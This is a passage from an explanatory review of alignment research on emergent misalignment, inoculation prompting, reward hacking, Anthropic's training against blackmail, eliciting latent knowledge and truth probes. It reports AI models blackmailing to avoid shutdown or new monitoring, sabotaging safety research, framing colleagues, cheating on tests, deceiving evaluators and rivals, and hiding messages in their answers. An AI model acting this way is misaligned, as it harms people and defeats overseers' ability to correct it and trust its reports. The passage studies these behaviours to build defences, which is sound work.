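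The effects of narrow fine-tuning also depend on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on each test question before narrow fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how safe its answers were afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining in an artificial world where each task had a normal version and a "misaligned" one. When pretraining included more of the misaligned version, later narrow training on a hard task had a larger relative effect in other domains. This rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of the effect on the task itself.

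### Penalties and extra examples

A developer who wants a model to change in one domain only has to build that preference into training. Kaczér and colleagues compared five ways of doing so:

- A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original one on the fine-tuning examples.
- A penalty on internal activity charges it for the squared distance between its activations and the original model's.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" pattern to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. With the pattern already pushing towards harmful answers, the weights have less reason to move that way.
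- Interleaving mixes in ordinary helpful answers to harmless requests, here 5% as many as the fine-tuning examples.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave during training and leaves it out afterwards.

To see how much each method impairs learning on harmless tasks, they also trained models on three such tasks. The first was arithmetic in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division had swapped meanings. The second was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third was school mathematics, for which they used reinforcement learning on a smaller model that started at 66.3% accuracy. The second column below is an average over the four harmful datasets, and the others give accuracy on the harmless tasks.

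| Method | Misaligned answers | Swapped symbols | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.8% | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Penalty on internal activity | 18.8% | 29.4% | 39.5% | not tested |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 28.5% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
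| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.1% | 40.3% | not tested |

The KL penalty prevented most of the spread, but with it the model could not learn the swapped symbols at all. The original model also scored zero in Faroese, yet the penalty did no harm there, so its resistance to good and bad changes alike can't be the whole explanation. It may matter that the swapped symbols contradict what the model has already learned, while Faroese mostly adds to it. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would hurt performance on real tasks. They also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that the misalignment returns after a little further training without the penalty.

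Preventive steering worked best against misalignment, but in reinforcement learning it left the model worse at mathematics than before training. A weaker version left accuracy at 66.0%, no improvement over the model before training. The steering probably makes the answers that the model generates and learns from worse.

Interleaving had the best overall results when the researchers chose the extra examples carefully. They wanted examples on which aligned and misaligned models disagree, so they scored each candidate by

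(L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where L_aligned is an aligned model's loss on the answer, L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. Ignoring ε, an answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5, while one with losses of 1.02 and 1.0 scores only 0.02 and would teach the model little about which solution the developers want. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which tended to make the trained model incoherent, so the researchers filtered those out.

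The researchers scored examples from each dataset using misaligned models that had not been trained on that dataset. For insecure code, they used models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice, and the selected examples still cut misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0.3%.

About 270 extra examples were enough, and the model still learned the harmful task. On held-out requests from the four training domains, it gave misaligned answers 36% of the time with or without the extra examples. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training does not produce it. In the two-weight model, adding one ordinary request with a harmless answer to the training data requires g = 0, so c = 1 is the only exact fit.

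### Inoculation prompting

For inoculation prompting, Kaczér and colleagues replaced the language model's standing instructions during training with "You are an evil, malicious assistant." The earlier model shows why this can help. Suppose the instruction adds 0.8 to the tendency to give a harmful answer before any training. On a programming request with the instruction, training then has to add only 0.2, which gradient descent divides equally among the general tendency, the code-specific tendency and the effect of the instruction. After training, the tendency on other requests without the instruction is about 0.07, compared with 0.5 if the model had been trained without it.

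With the instruction, it is 0.93. This matches a known weakness of the method, called conditional misalignment, in which instructions that resemble the training instruction still bring out the bad behaviour. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing examples of a model reporting on itself into the training data reduced this problem. In a version of GPT-4.1 trained to express unpopular aesthetic preferences, these self-reports also prevented misalignment better than inoculation prompting or ordinary interleaving. But at the highest proportion tested, they increased the number of training examples by 50%, while an inoculation prompt adds none.

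Inoculation prompting had only a modest effect on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, though Kaczér and colleagues found that it worked well on the 32-billion-parameter one. It has attracted more interest as a defence against the effects of reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks with tests that the models could cheat. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was to tell the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, after which they still cheated but did not develop the other misbehaviour.

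Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. They then measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that acted out conversations with the model. The other two came from fictional scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking the law.

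Models that learned to cheat without an inoculation prompt became clearly more misaligned. Models given a prompt saying that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour cheated just as much, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026), with other models and environments, in which inoculation prompting made no measurable difference.

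### The same belief from documents

An inoculation prompt protects a model only if someone adds it to the training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could acquire the same belief beforehand and carry it into training that its developers do not control. They wrote roughly 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. One was a magazine-style article on how AI safety researchers came to value exploits. They trained Llama on these documents and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

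The documents seemed to work, in that the model praised reward hacking, defended this view in debates, applied it to related questions and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without. Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents made the model more likely to obstruct the monitoring system. The difference remained significant without the monitoring scenario.

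In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents did judge actions this way more often after it learned to cheat, although learning to cheat has no such effect on the ordinary model. Documents can therefore influence how a model generalises from later training. Jose and Stastny suggest that creating a new association is easier than breaking an old one, and that the model had probably learned from pretraining to associate cheating with being bad. But the two sets of documents also differ in other ways, and all these results come from one model and one set of tasks.

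The experiment shows that what a model says after training can be a poor guide to whether the training method worked. In every interview the model seemed to have adopted the belief, but the trained belief did not provide the protection that the same idea provided as a prompt.

### Teaching reasons

Developers can also train a model on good behaviour and the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the AI company Anthropic tried this after its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They think the main cause was that the safety training consisted almost entirely of chat and included hardly any cases of a model acting on its own with software tools. They suggest that in such cases the model fell back on what it had learned from its pretraining text to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Claude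 Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of scenario, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate started at 22%. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Size | Misbehaviour |
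|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good choices and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the model turning down a temptation very similar to those in the test. To get the reasoning for the third row, the researchers told the model to think carefully about ethics while it wrote its responses, then deleted this instruction before training, so the model learned to give such responses without being asked. Inoculation prompting instead keeps the instruction in training so that the behaviour remains tied to it.

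The advice data are the most interesting because they differ so much from the test. The user has the dilemma, and the model only discusses it. Yet these data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text. The benefit depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step the rate was 19%, so the conversations about ethics did little by themselves. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from actions. That is plausible, but the rewritten responses were probably better in several ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the other improvements.

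Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures are for blackmail alone, so they aren't comparable with the 22% above. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, so they had not fully taken on the character in the documents.

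### Conflicting results and different tests

Lindsey wrote on behalf of another team at Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results partly support this. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

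The two accounts differ more on training on reasons. The model trained on advice also did best in the automated audit, which is evidence of broad improvement. But an audit covers only the situations its designers thought of, and Kutasov and colleagues say theirs cannot rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A model could have a low blackmail rate in fictional scenarios and still do such things.

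The opposite results for training on documents are easier to reconcile. The later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, which the documents also encouraged, but it rewarded cheating in Jose and Stastny's. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages it.

Other work conflicts with theirs more directly. Jose and Stastny cite Korbak and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, who found that the benefits of training on alignment documents often disappeared after further training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. They also cite Khursheed and colleagues (2026), who found that adding documents to constitution-based chat training brought no improvement. The results may differ because Anthropic's documents were better or more numerous. Kutasov and colleagues saw larger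 gains with more text, but nobody has compared the different sets of documents on the same model.

Data quality may also explain the uneven replication of OpenAI's work on rewarding good traits, such as truthfulness, in realistic situations. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, confirmed on the open model GPT-OSS-20B that this kind of reinforcement learning improves behaviour in new domains and on separate alignment tests. The gains were much smaller on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training scenarios were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

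## Honest and merely convincing answers with the same training loss

Developers can check an AI system's answers only when they can find out the truth. For other questions, they need the system to report what it knows, but a system that reports what people would believe can have the same training loss. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name, which is often shortened to ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its internal calculations but doesn't reveal in its output.

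### A diamond and two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond. It contains so many sensors and machines that people can't operate it themselves, so an AI system does. One part of the system, the predictor, takes what a camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

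Some sequences would make the video look good without protecting the diamond. The machinery might replace the diamond with a perfect fake, for example, or put a picture in front of the lens. More cameras would stop simple tricks, but a powerful enough search could find a plan that fools all of them.

To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after such a swap, the predictor has to represent the swap in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues mean roughly this when they say that it "knows" about the swap. They therefore add a second output, the reporter, which has access to those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly when people can't be sure.

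Two very different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and translates it into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude from them.

| Event | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
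|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | present | present | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | missing | missing | yes |
| A thief hides the theft behind a crude photograph | An obvious photograph | missing | missing | yes |
| The machinery swaps in a perfect fake | A diamond | missing | present | no |

The reporters disagree only about the perfect fake, which the training data can't include because people would label it wrongly. In training, the truth always matches what a viewer would believe, just as the two sensors' readings always moved together. If training produces the human simulator, questioning it won't protect the diamond, because it will give a reassuring answer about any plan that fools people.

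A labelling error breaks this tie in favour of the human simulator. Suppose a fake fooled the labeller on one of 10,000 training questions. The human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 9,999. If the direct translator gave the mistaken label a probability of 1%, its average loss would rise by −log(0.01)/10,000, or about 0.0005. A modest penalty on the human simulator could outweigh that. With 1,000 such mistakes, the difference would be about 0.46, which is much harder to outweigh.

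Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside and look for a way to favour honest answers over merely convincing ones when both have the same training loss. In each round, one side proposes a training method and the other looks for a conceivable case, however unlikely, where it would return a bad reporter. A counterexample therefore shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice.

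### Better training data

The obvious remedy, adding examples on which the two reporters disagree, would rule out only some simulations of a human viewer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose the operator exploits one of 100 software flaws that viewers could have thought of but didn't. A simulation of an ordinary viewer would get the label wrong, but a simulation of an extremely thorough viewer who checks for all 100 flaws would get it right. The thorough simulation would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

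AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one that can also explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare a successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. If explanation takes far more computation, the predictor will use facts that people still don't know, even with assistants, and some attacks will depend on those facts.

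Their third proposal is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. But the best picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief, and then people couldn't use it to label examples. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

### Five penalties and their counterexamples

More data might never distinguish the reporters, so the developers could try adding a penalty that is lower for the direct translator.

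One candidate is a penalty on complexity. The human simulator must contain a model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator seems to need only a dictionary linking human concepts to parts of the predictor. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor describes a room in terms of solid objects, counting the people in the room is easy. If it uses molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer makes it harder to specify which patterns are people. Eventually the dictionary may be larger than the human model, and the penalty then favours the human simulator.

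A penalty on computation time is more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator can look up the answer, while the human simulator has to simulate a person's reasoning for every question. The penalty can still fail if the training questions are easy, because finding the answer inside a predictor with 10 trillion variables may take more computation than simulating the limited reasoning a person needs. Harder questions don't necessarily help, because neither reporter could answer some of them, such as questions about the contents of an encrypted message. But Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that there is a set of questions on which direct translation always takes less computation, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones.

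The reporters also need different parts of the predictor's calculation: only the human simulator needs the predicted video, which is computed last. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and much later the screen tears. The predictor will represent the theft before it represents the tear that would alert a viewer. The developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation behind the results it reads, as well as for its own.

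In the counterexample, a careful thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond permanently, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After that, viewers are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter could answer "present" as soon as it determines either that the diamond will be safe or that viewers will think so. It would often finish before an honest reporter, and so receive a lower penalty.

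Another proposal exploits the direct translator's close dependence on its predictor. The translator might use a rule such as "the diamond is present if variables 38 and 187 are equal", which would produce nonsense if someone rearranged the predictor's variables. The human simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it would work with many predictors, and the developers could penalise it for that. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking that it has the expected predictor and giving nonsensical answers if it doesn't. This check requires a stored description of the predictor, which might make the human simulator too complicated for training to select. However, even a huge predictor can have a short description if it simulates a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

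The fifth penalty is for answers that are inconsistent across inputs. Suppose two nearly identical plans both hide a theft behind a screen, but the edge of the screen is visible in only one of them. The human simulator will report tampering only in that case, which looks suspicious when someone compares the answers. If the developers choose the comparisons at random, a dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of possible situations, so answering honestly may take less computation.

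A reporter could instead learn to give whatever answers pass the consistency checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is always possible, because more than one set of answers can be consistent, and that it will sometimes take little computation. They describe their argument for this as far from watertight.

Despite these counterexamples, Christiano and colleagues were fairly optimistic. They thought that penalties on computation gave the direct translator a meaningful advantage, especially when combined with consistency checks. They also saw significant promise in penalising reporters that work with many predictors, at least when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, as they thought it typically would be.

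They at first thought the hard part would be finding any loss that prefers the direct translator. By the end they doubted that there was a fundamental difficulty, as opposed to "a slew of technical difficulties with particular approaches". Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The 2022 prize contest

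The Alignment Research Center, which had published the original work, held a contest in January and February 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. With 24 honourable mentions, the total came to $274,000. The judges gave prizes to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples listed so far. Winning proposals did not have to solve the problem, and the judges then described further counterexamples to the main types.

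The most popular type of winning proposal gave the reporter's answers to a second AI and rewarded the reporter if they helped it with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, while the direct translator's answers also depend on what is really happening in the vault. Rewarding answers only for varying doesn't work, because a human simulator could pick at random among the stories that fit the video, so the proposals required the answers to be useful.

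The counterexample is steganography, or hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions that people can't check. A reporter that chooses the ten answers freely can send the second system any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 messages. True answers usually convey less, because some answers are more likely than others. To prevent such codes, many proposals restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent. That makes a code much harder to use, but the video always leaves some details open, such as whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and a reporter might still hide a message in its answers about them.

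Sam Marks won a prize for proposing a requirement that the reporter be continuous. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in one second, then halves the time on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe. A penalty on sudden changes would favour the direct translator if the developers could measure how much the world had changed.

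They could try to measure this by the change in the predictor's internal state. But a predictor might store its description of the world as sentences, and inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can greatly change its meaning. With such a predictor, honest answers would also change a lot after some small changes in its internal state.

### An impossibility theorem

Each of these counterexamples targets a particular method. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a result about a whole class of methods. They consider an AI that answers questions and an evaluator (a person or an automatic system) that judges the answers.

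Let Y be the hidden fact that a question asks about, x what the AI observes, and E the answer that the evaluator thinks is right. The AI's reward is 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. The main definitions are as follows:

- **Truthful:** the answer equals Y.
- **Honest:** the answer is the value y with the highest probability P_A(Y = y | x), where P_A represents the AI's own beliefs.
- **Evaluation simulator:** an AI that gives the answer the evaluator is most likely to think right, which is the y with the highest P(E = y | x). The human simulator is one example.
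- **Robustly capable in training:** the AI earns the highest possible average reward on every kind of data available for training.
- **Training strategy:** a reward that depends only on what the developers can observe, a way of collecting data, and a learning algorithm.
- **Indifferent:** for all the developers know, the strategy may return any AI that is robustly capable in training.

An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee overrules a correct call in the mistaken belief that someone has bribed the linesmen. But Friedl and colleagues also prove that for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers can therefore reasonably reward true answers where they can check them.

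One of their theorems is that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator. Suppose that in one kind of scene the diamond is missing 90% of the time, but evaluators judge it present 80% of the time. The honest answer, "missing", earns an average of 0.2, while "present" earns 0.8. An error favours the human simulator only if a model can predict it. If evaluators can see the truth but randomly press the wrong key 10% of the time, "missing" earns 0.82 and "present" earns 0.18.

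For the main theorem, the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. The theorem states that an indifferent training strategy may then return an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI. The proof has four steps:

1. Compare two rewards. One gives 1 for the answer most likely to be true, and the other gives 1 for matching the evaluator.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best by both rewards there.
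3. Take an AI that does as well as possible on the reward for matching the evaluator, in training and everywhere else. By step 2 it is robustly capable in training, so an indifferent strategy may return it.
4. In the situation where the evaluator would be wrong, this AI gives the evaluator's answer, although its own beliefs favour a different one.

This is the same argument as for the mouse that learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even with perfect feedback in training.

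The result assumes that the AI makes no mistakes about what it observes, that each question asks for the value of one variable, and that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables. Sharing variables rules out an ontology mismatch, which should make honesty easier to achieve. This makes it more striking that the result still holds.

The assumption of indifference is much stronger. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator can earn equal scores without being equally possible results of training. In CoinRun, for example, two goals earned equal scores, but every random seed led to the same one. If a training method's inductive bias favoured honesty as reliably, the method wouldn't be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Indifference is defined in terms of what developers know, so they might also avoid the theorem's conclusion by learning more about the biases of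 methods they already use.

The theorem rules out only being certain that training will avoid an evaluation simulator. The chance of getting one could be one in a million or close to 100%. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, where a direct translator and a human simulator differ even when their answers agree. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

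### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to change how a model generalises from feedback they know to be faulty. They add a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they give the model a description of an ideal evaluator that did not appear in training and hope the model will behave accordingly.

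In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political answers written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each example included a label for the viewpoint from which an evaluator would judge the answer. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED" and had another language model judge whether its answers treated the two sides equally.

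| Model | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with labels shuffled at random | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Not trained on the biased answers | 82.0% |

The shuffled labels show that the labels have to be correct and that just adding text to the prompt isn't enough. But correct labels undid less than half of the damage from the biased data. The judge was also closely related to the model that wrote the training answers, so Harris and colleagues are cautious about the size of the effect.

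In their other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user had solved a simple addition correctly. Rejecting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1, while approving it earned a reward s between 0.5 and 1.5, which the prompt gave as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. In tests at a level of 0%, models trained with correct labels wrongly approved a sum in 21.6% of all cases on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. About half of the sums were wrong, so the model without labels approved nearly all of the wrong ones. The runs with correct labels varied widely, and three of the nine stayed sycophantic.

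The step from training to testing was fairly small. Whenever s was below 1, the honest answer already earned the higher reward in training, so the model only had to continue that pattern. In the diamond example, people can't reward honest answers about a perfect fake at any level. A model could also interpret "an evaluator who is never fooled" as one who has never noticed being fooled. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not take a description of a hypothetical evaluator at face value, and say this problem deserves more attention.

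### Training with easy labels or none

The original plan for the vault was to train the model on easy questions and hope it would answer hard ones honestly. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Llama models, along with methods that use no labels. One label-free method searches a model's internal activity for a quantity that takes confident, opposite values when the model reads "Is this claim true? Yes" and "Is this claim true? No".

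Properties besides truth also take opposite values on the two versions of a claim. If the prompt mentions a character who agrees with some claims and disagrees with others, whether the character agrees is one such property. Consistency can't distinguish it from truth, so the method may find whichever is more prominent in the model's activity.

To test this, the researchers paired correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, and in some tests added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. They also used political statements that differed in both accuracy and leaning. Most methods picked up the leaning of these statements even when the researchers prompted for accuracy. No method was reliable in such cases, when nearly all the training examples were correct, or when some questions had no definite answer. Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods helped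 only partly.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a design with stricter consistency requirements. The model has to state in plain language which hidden facts its predictions rely on, and training penalises it if the probabilities it gives those facts are inconsistent with each other. This is close to the inconsistency penalty of Christiano and colleagues, and a consistent false story is a possible counterexample here too. The paper acknowledges that the design doesn't fully solve the problem, but argues that its safety guarantees don't require a full solution.

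### Reading the model's internal activity

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train an adapter for a model and switch it on only after the model has answered. The model then reviews its own answer as an "honest persona", with access to internal activity that an outside reader can't see.

The training reviews have the same problem as the labels in the vault. If someone could write them from the answer alone, the adapter might learn only to imitate an outside reviewer. Dietz and colleagues therefore had each task answered twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that encouraged misbehaviour, and told the language model that wrote the reviews which answer was which.

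The method was tested on a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. When asked directly, this model never admitted exploiting them. With the best adapter, it flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a flaw and correctly cleared 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama model that read the same answers flagged 46.1% of those that exploited a flaw. An adapter trained without any examples related to reward hacking did about as well as the best one.

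That is a large improvement, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from reading internal activity. The ordinary Llama model had never learned about the invented flaws, while the model under test could have recognised them by rereading its answer. Using the internal activity that had produced the answer also gave worse results than recomputing it with the adapter switched on, reaching only 85% and 87% overall accuracy.

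Dietz and colleagues tried to separate the two sources of information in a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B. They swapped the instructions attached to the answers, so that a review based on the instructions would go wrong. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points when Gemma reviewed its own answers, and by 4.5 points when it was trained and tested on another model's answers, about which it had no inside knowledge. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning, so surface clues account for roughly half of the effect. The method also detected invented statistics very poorly unless its training covered them, perhaps because the model doesn't represent such statistics as false.

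A linear probe is a simpler way to read internal activity. It predicts some property from a weighted sum of activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the same tie can occur with a probe as with the reporters. In the paper's game, a prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the truth and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on cases with allies could be measuring either.

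Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play this game until it deceived the rival every time, then scored probes by how often they ranked a random case with bit 1 above one with bit 0. A probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activity, so the truth could still be read from it. In two other models, which always gave rivals the same answer, ally-only probes scored 0.82 and 0.97. Data from allies alone therefore didn't determine what a probe would measure.

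This is a toy game, and the secret bit is in the prompt, so the successful probe may only be finding a copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. More importantly, it needed correct labels from cases where the model was deceiving someone. Jayabahu could provide them because the experiment set the bit, but the vault's owners have no such labels for a perfect fake.

Other work finds similar confusions in more varied tests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that in common training data for probes, true statements also tend to be likely ones, and that the data don't separate the assistant's own beliefs from those of a character it is playing. The paper therefore introduces test sets in which truth conflicts with likelihood, the character's beliefs or obedience to instructions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B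 transferred well between five kinds of true and false statement but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Training on all the kinds together gave high accuracy on each, but developers can do this only for kinds of lie they already know how to label.

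## Testing which solution was learned

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, developers can't use ordinary held-out data to find out which one a training run produced. Wherever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so two classifiers that each misclassify 1% of the held-out images disagree on at most 2% of them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes this point about near-optimal sets in general. But the same two classifiers may disagree on every image of a kind that is missing from the held-out data.

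*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with pictures of three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A pointer below 5 selects the left digit, and any other pointer selects the right one. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training pictures, digits of 5 or more were reddish and those below 5 were greenish, so colour predicted the label as well as shape did.

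Image networks trained on 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on held-out ones. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either recolouring it or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks' answers differed from the intended rule on 26% of the edits. A rule based on colour differs from the intended rule equally often, so the networks had learned to use the colours.

More pictures of the same kind would not have helped, because the training pictures contain no information about whether the shape rule or the colour rule is right. The two rules disagree on 26% of the edits, so any network must disagree with at least one of them on 13% or more. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, the networks' error on the edits fell to 3%.

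### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. A stratified test reports results separately for subgroups of ordinary test data. Lee and colleagues mention a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain to treat it, so a model could learn to look for the drain. Suppose 80% of these patients have a drain, and a model detects the condition in 98% of them but in only 50% of those without one. It detects 88% of cases overall but misses half of the untreated patients. A stratified test would show this, but only if the data include enough untreated patients and someone has recorded who had a drain.

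A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Developers might add noise to photographs or collect them with a different camera. The corrupted photographs on which 50 copies of one image classifier scored so differently were one such test. But an average can hide changes in individual answers. A skin lesion model could be 90% accurate on the same photographs with and without surgical ink. If the two sets of mistakes are on entirely different patients, removing the ink changes the diagnosis for 20% of all patients.

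A contrastive test would reveal those changes, because it compares the outputs for paired inputs that differ in one respect. The tester doesn't need to know the correct outputs, only that the difference shouldn't affect them. In the two-weight model, changing the input from (2, 1) to (0, 1) imitates a failure of the first sensor. The intended weights (0, 2) predict 2 for both inputs, while the weights (1, 0) predict 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

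*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses pairs of original and edited inputs to limit how high a model's error rate on the edited inputs can be. If a model is wrong about an edited input, either it was already wrong about the original or the edit changed its answer. Its error rate on edited inputs is therefore at most its error rate on the originals plus the rate at which edits change its answers. This assumes that the edits don't change the correct answer. Automatic editing tools sometimes do change it, so people have to check a sample of the edits.

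Suppose a model has an ordinary error rate of 3%, edits change its answer 2% of the time, and the check shows that at most 10% of the edits are faulty. Valid edits then change its answer at most 2%/0.9 = 2.2% of the time, so its error rate on them is at most 3% + 2.2% = 5.2%, plus an allowance for sampling error. This limit applies only to the kinds of edit in the test, made one at a time, and it assumes that the edits that pass the automatic filter are a fair sample of the inputs.

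### Training on the edited inputs

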